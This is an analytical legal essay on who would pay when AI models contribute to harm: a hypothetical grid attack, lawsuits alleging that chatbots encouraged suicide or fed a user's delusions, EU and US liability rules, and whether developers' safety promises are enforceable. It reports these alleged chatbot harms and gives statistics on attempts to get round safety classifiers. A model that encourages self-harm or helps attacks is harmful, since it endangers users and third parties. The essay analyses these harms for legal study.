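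But even if a model counts as a product, its developer is liable only if the product is defective, and a dangerous tool is not necessarily defective. A gun that fires accurately is not defective merely because a murderer used it. The widow would have to argue that the model's weak safeguards made its design defective. Courts often judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, so she would face much of the same dispute about reasonable care. The bar on purely economic loss generally applies to product claims as well, so the factory owner would be no better off.

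Product liability also requires commercial sale or distribution. Ramakrishnan points out that it would not cover harm from stolen models, models the developer uses only internally, or many open-source releases. The first two gaps are serious for extreme harms because a very dangerous model could be stolen or used internally, and cause damage, before anyone could buy it. Negligence law covers all these cases, at least in principle.

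Weil and the legal scholar Renee Henson have both argued that strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities should apply to AI. Ramakrishnan sees two obstacles in existing doctrine. Courts have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things and not to those who sell them, so it would fit a criminal who misused a model better than the model's developer. And under the American Law Institute's latest summary of the law, an activity in common use cannot qualify. That requirement will become harder to meet as more companies build models with dangerous capabilities, even though the total danger could increase.

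He also doubts that courts could say which capabilities count as abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid on its own looks abnormally dangerous, but it is less clear whether one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code, would qualify. He thinks any sensible answer would depend on how much risk each capability creates and what justifies releasing it, which courts already consider in negligence cases. This argument is less convincing for the most extreme capabilities, because a legislature could name a few of them and accept some awkward borderline cases. But no legislature has passed such a statute, so a victim suing today could not rely on one.

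### Speech and publishing defences

Section 230, which covers users' posts, would probably not protect the developer. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that Section 230 does not address software in general, and that when a model writes attack code, the developer's own system has generated the text. A developer might argue that the output only reworks other people's material, but this argument is weak when the code is new.

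The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, may be a better defence if the model only provided information and the criminal carried out the attack. Courts have long been reluctant to hold publishers liable for what readers do, but they have made exceptions. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed families to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer followed its instructions. The publisher had conceded, for that case, that it meant to help criminals, which no frontier developer would do. The defence looks weaker if the model carried out part of the attack, since breaking into a control system is hard to describe as speech.

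Since 2026, a California statute has also prevented defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. It would matter most if the grid example were changed so that an agent attacked the grid without any criminal telling it to.

### Where the chatbot cases stand

Chatbot injury cases make up most of the litigation so far. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, maker of the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), her suit alleged that he had fallen in love with one of the service's characters, and that the company failed to alert her or offer help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

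In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in the conversations, and she declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Her ruling does not bind other courts. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle Garcia's case and four related ones from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, before any jury had decided whether the chatbots were defective or had caused a death.

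The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their teenage son to kill himself, and that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch a model a day before a Google announcement. They also allege that Sam Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. The court does not appear to have ruled on the merits. At least seven more suits against OpenAI followed on a single day in November 2025, and others have come since. Ramakrishnan takes the Raine allegations as some evidence that plaintiffs will look for proof of specific failures inside a company, even where the chatbot's behaviour already looks bad enough on its own.

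Another pair of suits concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate alleges that the chatbot fed his delusion that she was trying to kill him, and her estate has sued separately. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss his estate's suit merely because her estate's was under way in state court. That decision was procedural, but the claim for Adams matters to the grid victims because she, like them, was killed by someone else who had been using the model.

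State governments have sued too. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI (analysed in Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at serious risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Florida sued OpenAI in June and in September asked a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. In response to Florida's earlier criminal investigation, OpenAI had said that "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime". Kentucky and Pennsylvania have sued Character Technologies.

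Unlike the widow, a state suing under consumer-protection law can argue that a company misled the public without proving that the deception killed anyone. It can also seek changes to the product before a disaster, which a damages claim cannot do. But civil penalties generally go to the state, so a victim who wants compensation usually still has to bring her own claim.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection late on 12 October 2026. It listed assets and liabilities of between $50 million and $100 million each, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, and it hopes to settle all the legal claims against it through the bankruptcy court. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* confirms the filing and the plan for Disney to pay $20 million to license the company's intellectual property. The company says it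 will close the service if no one buys the business.

The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, mainly on computing and staff, so the lawsuits alone may not explain its bankruptcy. A year of those losses would roughly equal the high end of its estimate of its assets. Still, the bankruptcy shows that people with claims over a handful of deaths can face an insolvent defendant. Frontier developers have far more money, but they would also face much larger claims after the grid attack.

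None of these suits has tested a developer's liability for hundreds of deaths. The typical claim, like those of Garcia and the Raines, is that a chatbot harmed its own user through a long relationship with him. In the grid example, the user got what he wanted, and the people who died had never used the model. The early rulings make it harder for a developer to get every AI claim dismissed at the start, but they are poor evidence of who would win at trial.

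### The European rules

The European Union has chosen strict liability for defective software. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states have to write into their own national law, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the Directive treats software as a product however the company supplies it, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software from outside a commercial activity.

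If the blackout hit Europe and the model was recent enough, the widow would not have to show that anyone was careless. She would have to show that the model was defective, that her husband died, and that the defect caused his death. The Directive gives her several kinds of help with the evidence:

- A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
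- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect, or its causal role, was likely.

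The developer can rebut each of these presumptions. In most member states, it can also defend itself by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. This could be a powerful defence for a new technology, though a developer that had published warnings about cyberattacks would struggle to use it.

The Directive still leaves open whether being useful to a criminal makes a model defective. Courts must consider the safety that people are entitled to expect, including safety-related cybersecurity, and the widow would argue that people are entitled to expect a model not to help black out a region. She may have an easier claim against the maker of the grid's control software if the criminal got in through a flaw in it. That software is also a product, and its maker cannot reduce its liability by blaming the hacker. The software company might therefore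 have to pay under strict liability while the AI developer was still disputing whether its model was defective.

The Directive imposes strict liability but limits who can claim and for what. Only natural persons can claim, not companies. The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property used only for work, data used professionally, and purely economic loss. A family whose pipes froze and burst could claim for the damage to their home, however small, but a self-employed shopkeeper could not claim for a week's lost trade. Claimants have three years from when they know of the damage, the defect and the person responsible, and normally no more than ten years from when the product reached the market. Models already on the market before the deadline stay under the older rules.

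The developer cannot avoid this liability through a contract with a customer, because the liability is to the injured person.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with claims based on fault. It would not have created strict liability, but it would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. Companies as well as individuals could have used it to claim for any kind of loss their national law recognised, so it might have helped some of the businesses that the product rules leave out. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

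On 22 October 2026, the centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over whether to bring back the withdrawn AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a liability act that also covered testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks without human help.

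Kokalari's answer would do little for the widow. The AI Act regulates how companies build and supply AI, and the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such a fine might deter carelessness, but it goes into public funds, and the Act gives victims no right to compensation. A breach could still help her indirectly if a court accepted that the developer had broken a mandatory safety rule and therefore presumed the model defective.

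### The UK proposal and the victims' positions compared

The United Kingdom may move in the same direction as the EU. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI systems as products under the UK's strict liability regime. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and it expects to publish a final report in late 2027, according to Legal 500. The government would then decide whether to legislate. For now, an English widow would probably have to rely on negligence, and *Spartan Steel* would limit what an English factory owner could recover.

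The table compares what victims of the grid attack could claim from the developer in the United States and the EU. The EU column applies if the model reached the market after 9 December 2026.

| Victim | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Widow of the man on the ventilator | Can sue for negligence, but must prove carelessness and overcome the argument that the criminal caused the death | Need not prove carelessness, but must show that a defect in the model caused the death, possibly with the help of presumptions |
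| Family whose pipes burst | As for the widow, for the damage to their home | As for the widow, for the damage to their home |
| Factory with no physical damage | Usually nothing | Nothing under the Directive; possibly a claim under national fault law |
| Electricity company with wrecked equipment | Can sue for negligence over the equipment, subject to any contract with the developer | Nothing under the Directive; possibly a claim under national fault law, subject to any contract |

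The factory owner's prospects in Europe would depend on the country. French law has no general bar on claims for purely economic loss, so he could recover his losses there if he proved fault and a sufficiently direct link to them. German law mainly protects specific interests such as life, health and property, and a week of lost orders would probably not qualify.

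## Can a developer's public promise become a legal duty?

In the July 2026 version of its safety policy, Anthropic says of models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections." ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic promises to keep these at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which it described in early 2025. Anthropic reported that in an automated test, those classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. An expert witness could therefore check whether the company had kept this promise, which is not true of most sentences in safety frameworks.

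The promise does not cover cyberattacks, so suppose instead that the criminal in the grid example used the model to help make a chemical weapon, which killed 200 people. Suppose also that six months earlier the company had weakened its classifiers to cut computing costs and told nobody. (Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this.) The widow of one victim wants to enforce the promise. The table shows the legal routes, most of which are open only to people other than her.

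| Route | Who can sue | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent undertaking | Injured people and bereaved families | Compensation |
| Ordinary negligence, with the promise as evidence | The same | Compensation |
| Recklessness, with public warnings as evidence | The same | Punitive damages, on top of compensation |
| Deception under the FTC Act | The Federal Trade Commission | An order to stop, and penalties for breaking the order |
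| Misstatement under securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Investors' losses; penalties |
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Public benefit corporation law | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Usually a court order, or a payment to the company |

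### Negligent undertaking

Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's older summary of tort law, deals with people who undertake to protect others. Suppose a building owner hires a firm to inspect the lift, the firm does it carelessly, and the lift falls with an office worker inside. The worker can sue the firm even though she had no contract with it.

The rule applies only if the firm undertook a service for someone else that it should have recognised as necessary for a third person's safety, and its carelessness caused that person physical harm. The victim must also show one of three things: that the carelessness increased the risk, that the firm had taken over a duty the owner owed her, or that she or the owner relied on the firm. *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties* (2011) notes that the institute has since replaced this part of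 the Restatement. The new version keeps a similar rule, and many courts still cite the old section.

The widow would first have to identify whom the company was performing a service for. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), California's highest court rejected claims by women with silicone breast implants against Dow Chemical, which had researched the safety of silicones and shared its work with the affiliate that made the implants. The court held that this research was not a service Dow Chemical should have recognised as necessary to protect the women. The widow has a stronger case in one respect, because Anthropic named both the danger and the safeguard against it in its promise.

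But Anthropic made the promise to the world at large. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman said that a Yahoo employee had personally promised to have fake profiles of her taken down. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred her negligent undertaking claim but let her pursue a claim based on the promise itself. It added that a general policy of monitoring the site would not have been enough to support that claim. Gringras argues, in a draft on medical chatbots, that a closely related rule (section 323) applies when a model detects a life-threatening condition but does not disclose it. That is an easier case because the person harmed is the one receiving the service.

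The widow would also struggle with the second part of the rule. Courts usually compare the risk with what it would have been if the defendant had undertaken nothing, and the company would argue that weak classifiers are safer than none. Her best reply is that the company would never have released the model without the promised safeguards. Nobody else had a duty to screen the model's answers, so the company had not taken one over. Reliance would be hard to show through her husband, who had probably never heard of the policy, but she might find a business customer that left out its own filters because Anthropic had promised to run good ones.

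This makes negligent undertaking a weak claim. She may not need it, because the company probably owed her husband a general duty of care anyway. The claim would matter most if a judge accepted that a developer has no duty to protect people from its users' crimes.

### The promise as evidence of reasonable care

In an ordinary negligence claim, the widow would use the promise as evidence of how careful a reasonable company would have been. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, expects courts to base that standard on industry practice, companies' internal policies, voluntary frameworks and expert testimony. It also expects defendants to reply that plaintiffs are judging them with hindsight.

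States differ over how much a company's own rules count in deciding whether it was negligent. California courts let juries consider them as evidence of reasonable care, though breaking one does not prove negligence. New York's highest court held in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005) that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. A New York company could therefore argue that its promise went beyond reasonable care, and that it was still careful enough when it broke that promise.

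The promise may be more useful as evidence about costs. The newsletter fathomai explains that courts weigh how likely and how severe a harm was against the burden of preventing it. Suppose strong classifiers cost $10 million a year more to run than weak ones, and weakening them raised the yearly chance of an attack causing $2 billion in harm by one percentage point. Expected harm would rise by $20 million a year, twice the saving, so weakening them would be careless. A company that had publicly promised strong classifiers, and had run them for a year, could hardly say they were impractical or too expensive.

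Industry custom could also help her if rival developers still ran classifiers as strong as the old ones. Even if they had all weakened theirs, custom alone would not be a sufficient defense for the company, as *The T.J. Hooper* shows. Either way, she would have to prove that the old classifiers would probably have stopped this criminal.

### Public warnings

Foreseeability comes up at three stages of a negligence case: whether the company owed a duty, whether it was careless, and whether the harm was close enough to the carelessness. Abungu (2026) argues that courts should relax the foreseeability requirement where it makes it hard for people injured by autonomous AI agents to win, and considers this most urgent at the duty stage. Under existing law, a developer's public warnings could help injured people meet the requirement, because the developer can't easily call a harm unforeseeable after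 warning about it.

Warnings can also help to prove recklessness, which broadly means knowing of a serious risk, or of facts that make it obvious, and disregarding it. A warning proves only that the company knew of the risk. A company that warned of chemical weapons might well have been reckless if it then quietly weakened its classifiers to save money, but not if it kept them strong.

In California, a plaintiff who wants punitive damages must show malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than compensation requires. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in the conduct or approved it. The widow usually could not get punitive damages for her own loss, but her husband's estate could seek them if he lived for a time after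 the attack.

Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. The developers' own warnings are obvious evidence for such a claim. But organisations that have suffered no injury themselves often struggle to get a court to hear their case.

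### Deceiving customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC has to show that a company made a claim or omission that was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone suffered harm. The agency has long applied this rule to companies that break their own privacy promises, and a broken safety promise is similar. An AI developer might reply that its promise was not material, because hardly any consumer chooses a chatbot for its defences against chemical weapons. That reply is weaker for a developer that sells itself on safety, particularly to businesses.

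The FTC usually begins by ordering a company to stop, and penalties mostly come later, if the company violates the order. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the FTC has had much less power to make companies repay money. Facebook settled with the FTC in 2012 over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

Private citizens cannot sue under the FTC Act. Many state consumer laws do allow private suits, but California's main one requires the plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the deception. The widow's husband never bought anything from the company or read its policy.

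### Misleading investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, which gave investors new ways to sue. People who bought shares in the offering can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, had a material falsehood or omission. They do not have to prove that the company lied on purpose. A later buyer can also sue over other public statements under Rule 10b-5, but must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, and that the falsehood caused the loss.

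Suppose the company had already weakened its classifiers when it sold the shares, but the prospectus implied that they were intact. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each. If the price fell to $53 when this weakening became public, the buyers would lose up to $29.4 billion, almost 15 times the $2 billion that the 200 families could claim at $10 million a death. The company could reduce its liability by proving that something else caused part of the fall.

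A claim would be harder for people who bought on the stock market, because they must show that their shares came from the registered offering. Employees could sell some of their existing shares on the same market from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Investors have recovered money by suing over a company's safety claims. In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Shareholders alleged that the company had misrepresented its safety record, and the case settled for $265 million.

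Anthropic's prospectus would make such a claim difficult because it contains many warnings, including that safeguards such as classifiers could be circumvented, become outdated or be disabled by accident, according to NDTV Profit. An investor would probably have to show that the company described something as only a possibility when it had already happened, which some courts treat as misleading.

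Amodei was much less guarded on the day of the listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his promise to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Zvi concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and that most of Amodei's plan depends on the whole industry. A shareholder's lawyer would contrast the promise with that reading. But a broken promise is fraud only if the speaker never meant to keep it or knew of facts that made it misleading, and a change of mind a year later would not be enough.

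### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to making a safety framework legally binding. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about that risk, how the developer manages it, or whether the developer is following its framework. The prohibition does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The 200 deaths are well above the statute's threshold of 50, and chemical weapons are one of the dangers it lists.

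Even so, the attorney general might not be able to enforce Anthropic's promise about classifiers directly. Anthropic explains in a footnote to its safety policy that it addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. If the promise appeared only in the voluntary policy, breaking it would not in itself breach the duty to follow the statutory framework. The ban on misleading statements is wider, so the attorney general could sue if the company's next Risk Report falsely described the classifiers as intact, wherever the original promise appeared.

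The maximum penalty is small compared with Anthropic's revenue, which was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to The Tech Portal, or $1 million about every eight minutes. The attorney general could allege several violations, but it would take a great many for the total penalty to be significant to the company.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties. An earlier version set penalties of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but legislators dropped that ban from the final version.

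Neither statute gives victims a right to sue, though SB 53 lets employees sue if the company punishes them for reporting dangers. The widow might use a proven violation in her own negligence case, because California courts can presume carelessness when a defendant breaks a law meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. The company would reply that SB 53 is about transparency and was not written to set a standard of care. No court appears to have decided the point.

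### Why a public benefit corporation's purpose does not help victims

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a form of company that Delaware created in 2013. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose, on the prospectus cover, as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company's directors must balance this purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct.

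The widow is plainly one of those people, but this gives her no claim. Under section 365(b) of Delaware's corporate code, set out in Justia's *Duties of directors* (2018), the public benefit provisions create no duty from directors to any person because that person has an interest in the company's stated purpose or is materially affected by its conduct. She can still sue the company for ordinary negligence, but its stated purpose does not strengthen her claim.

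Only shareholders with a large enough stake can enforce the balancing duty. The current section 367, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title*, requires the plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. An older version, in Justia's *Derivative suits* (2019), covered only suits that shareholders bring on the company's behalf. The current version covers any action to enforce the duty, so plaintiffs cannot avoid the threshold by choosing another kind of suit.

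Going public lowered Anthropic's threshold from 2% of its outstanding shares to $2 million in shares, which a group of investors can meet with about 24,100 shares at $83. At the offering price, the company's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so 2% would have been $22 billion. The widow could in theory buy enough shares to qualify, but she would be suing as a shareholder over how the directors ran the company, and she would get no compensation for her husband's death.

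Even shareholders who meet the threshold would probably lose. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, a board is protected if it made an informed, disinterested decision that considered all three interests. OpenAI's charter is stricter as written, because on safety and security its board must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. But anyone who wants to enforce the balancing duty at OpenAI must meet the same threshold.

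The public benefit corporation form gives directors more freedom to put safety ahead of profit. Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled in 2026 that directors of such a corporation need not seek the highest price when they sell it, as Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains. But directors are also largely free to decide how much protection for the public is enough. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

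### Would companies simply promise less?

If courts and regulators held developers to their promises, the developers' lawyers would tell them to make fewer or vaguer ones. Some features of Anthropic's policy fit this prediction. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments", and it has replaced lists of required controls for future models with a requirement to make a strong argument for safety. The rewrite that removed the promise to pause came less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

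The timing is suggestive but weak evidence. Anthropic attributes the rewrite to competition and does not mention liability. It had already begun to make its requirements less prescriptive in October 2024, almost a year before California passed SB 53, citing technical reasons such as testing methods going out of date. Some later changes made the requirements stricter. Since July, for example, Anthropic has had to disclose when it removes material from the public version of a Risk Report.

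Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence of how liability affects a company's language. Its risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Securities law rewards a company for warning investors about a risk and can punish it for promising that the risk is under control, so we should expect long warnings and cautious promises. Zvi thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. The warnings still carry legal risk, because the widow could cite them too.

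Supporters of mandatory frameworks are partly right that a company cannot avoid liability by staying silent if the law makes it publish a framework and follow it. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover, but it lets the developer set its own risk thresholds and choose its safeguards. A developer can therefore write a modest framework and comply with it fully. It can also weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. To prevent this, legislators would have to set minimum safeguards themselves or give a regulator the power to reject a framework as too weak.

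Negligence law also limits what a company gains by promising less, because the company's duty of care does not come from the promise. If Anthropic deleted the sentence about ASL-3 and then weakened its classifiers, the widow would lose a useful piece of evidence. But she could still tell the jury that the company had removed a safeguard it knew how to build, had already paid for and had once thought necessary.

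## What happens when the damage exceeds what a developer can pay?

A judgment-proof developer, one that cannot pay everything it owes, would leave some of its victims unpaid and have less reason to prevent a disaster. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident and owe $100,000. He has the same financial reason to avoid that accident as one that would cost him $30,000.

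### How limited assets weaken precautions

Suppose that x is what a company spends on precautions, p(x) is the chance of a disaster, which falls as x rises, and h is the harm the disaster would do. Society does best if the company chooses the x that minimises

x + p(x) × h

Now suppose that the company has assets of y, is legally liable for all the harm, and cares only about its average financial result. It will choose the x that minimises

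x + p(x) × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the harm or the assets, whichever is smaller. If the assets are smaller, the company stops spending too early. Another dollar of precautions would prevent more than a dollar of expected harm, but it would save the company less than a dollar. Shavell proves that a company with few enough assets will take no precautions at all. (Money spent on precautions also leaves less for victims to collect, but he leaves out that complication, and so do the sums below.)

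In the grid example, suppose that a precaution costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of the $1 trillion loss from 1% to 0.5%. Society's expected loss falls from $10 billion to $5 billion, a saving of more than twice what the precaution costs. But a developer with only $130 billion to lose cuts its own expected payment by just $0.65 billion, from $1.3 billion to $0.65 billion, so the precaution leaves it $1.35 billion worse off on average. If we set aside regulation, criminal law and reputation, the developer would take the precaution only if it were morally committed enough to accept that cost.

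With a liability cap of $1 billion, the precaution would save the developer $5 million, which is 1/400 of what it costs.

These sums assume that the developer is liable for the whole trillion, but under current law it probably would not be. On the earlier illustrative figures, American victims could claim at most $52 billion, because most of the loss is business lost without physical damage. A developer with $130 billion could pay that in full if it did not have too many other debts. So for an attack on the grid, tort doctrine would weaken the developer's incentive more than its limited assets would. Assets would matter more in a disaster that mainly killed people, because the law does compensate for deaths. If a model helped someone start a pandemic that killed 100,000 people, the deaths alone would come to $1 trillion at $10 million each.

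| What the disaster would cost the developer or its shareholders | Expected saving from the precaution | Shortfall against its $2 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion (all the harm, or $1 trillion of share value) | $5 billion | None |
| $130 billion (all the developer's assets) | $0.65 billion | $1.35 billion |
| $52 billion (what American victims could claim) | $0.26 billion | $1.74 billion |
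| $1 billion (a liability cap) | $0.005 billion | $1.995 billion |

Limited assets also make a developer too willing to release a dangerous model. Without the precaution, the developer with $130 billion expects to pay $1.3 billion in damages, so it would release a model that brought in $3 billion of profit. But the expected harm is $10 billion, so releasing the model would be a mistake for society unless users gained at least $7 billion more from it than they paid.

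Shavell finds that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, because a company that takes proper care avoids negligence liability altogether. Under strict liability, the precaution only halves the developer's expected payments, so the developer would need at least $400 billion in assets to find it worth buying. Under negligence, the precaution would eliminate those payments, so $200 billion would be enough. But this requires courts to recognise that the precaution was reasonable and to blame its absence for any disaster that follows. Victims might well fail to prove causation here, because half of the blackouts would have happened even with the precaution.

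Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that raising a cap far beyond about $200 billion would probably make developers do less without making them more careful. He may be right if they run out of useful precautions to buy. But the precaution in the grid example is worth buying only for a strictly liable developer with more than $400 billion at stake. So a higher cap would make developers more careful only if expensive safety measures like this exist, and nobody has good figures on that.

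### What Anthropic has and what it owes

The $130 billion figure is close to what Anthropic actually held on 30 June 2026, when it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to passages of its prospectus that Zvi reproduces. The November share sale raised about $81 billion before fees. If Anthropic had spent none of its money since June, it would have about $213 billion. Under strict liability, the precaution would then save it $1.07 billion, still little more than half the precaution's cost.

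Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026). The loss has little bearing on what the company could pay victims. About $72 billion of it came from accounting charges, mainly because the notes that investors could convert into shares had become more valuable.

Anthropic's future bills matter more. The Wall Street Journal, which Zvi quotes, put Anthropic's cloud computing agreements at around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. They include $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft, which it owes whether or not it uses the computers. Zvi puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic can meet these bills out of revenue as long as customers keep paying, but after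 a disaster customers might leave, and it would still owe most of the money.

Shareholders may have even less to lose than the company's assets if they expect a government bailout. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Trout (2025) lists the prospect of a bailout among the things that can make a company less careful. A government might rescue a developer even after a catastrophe if the country's hospitals, banks and armed forces relied on that developer's models.

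### What a high share price changes

At the offering price, Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. If a disaster destroyed $1 trillion of that, the precaution would save shareholders $5 billion on average, as much as it saves society. Directors who thought only of the shareholders would buy it whenever they expected a disaster to wipe out more than $400 billion of share value, a little over a third of the total.

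The shares could fall that far without a lawsuit, for example if customers stopped trusting the company or governments banned its models. Some of the incentive would therefore survive a liability cap, but it would depend on investors, who might not react much. If the developer's liability was capped at $1 billion and its rivals were no safer, customers would have no better alternative, and the shares might recover within months.

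A high share price helps the victims much less. It reflects what investors will pay today for profits they expect later, and the company does not have that money in the bank. The company could sell new shares to pay damages, but only just after the blackout, when they might be worth very little.

Victims can sometimes take over part of the business, as happened after the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville went bankrupt in 1982. Its reorganisation put $1.7 billion, the bulk of the firm's value, into a trust for people made ill by asbestos. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) reports that by 1991 the trust had used up that money after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims, and that the remaining claims were worth an estimated $6 billion.

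### Where victims rank in a bankruptcy

When a company goes bankrupt, secured creditors, who have a claim on particular assets such as buildings or computers, get paid before injured people do. Injured people then share what is left with the general creditors, in proportion to what each is owed.

Suppose the developer goes bankrupt after the grid attack with $130 billion left. Victims have valid claims of $52 billion, and cloud companies claim $200 billion for broken contracts. The $200 billion is an invented figure, and the cloud companies would have to reduce their claim to account for computers they could rent to someone else. Everyone would get about 52 cents on the dollar, so the 200 families would collect about $1 billion of their $2 billion. If a bank had also lent the developer $50 billion against its assets, the bank would be repaid first. Everyone else would then get about 32 cents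 on the dollar, and the families would collect about $635 million.

The cloud companies chose to deal with the developer and could have asked for a deposit or a higher price to cover the risk, but the widow whose husband's ventilator failed had no such chance. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that these rules also give companies a reason to borrow, because the more of a company's funding comes from lenders, the less its shareholders can lose to injured people.

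### Subsidiaries and shareholders

Shareholders have limited liability, which means they can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. If the developer ran out of money with $870 billion of damages unpaid, its shareholders would owe the victims nothing.

A company can itself be a shareholder, so it can put a dangerous business into a subsidiary and protect everything else it owns. Hansmann and Kraakman describe this as the main way tobacco and hazardous waste companies shielded their assets. The tobacco company Philip Morris, for example, set up a holding company partly so that claims against one of its businesses would not reach the others. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil, which would move the risk outside the group.

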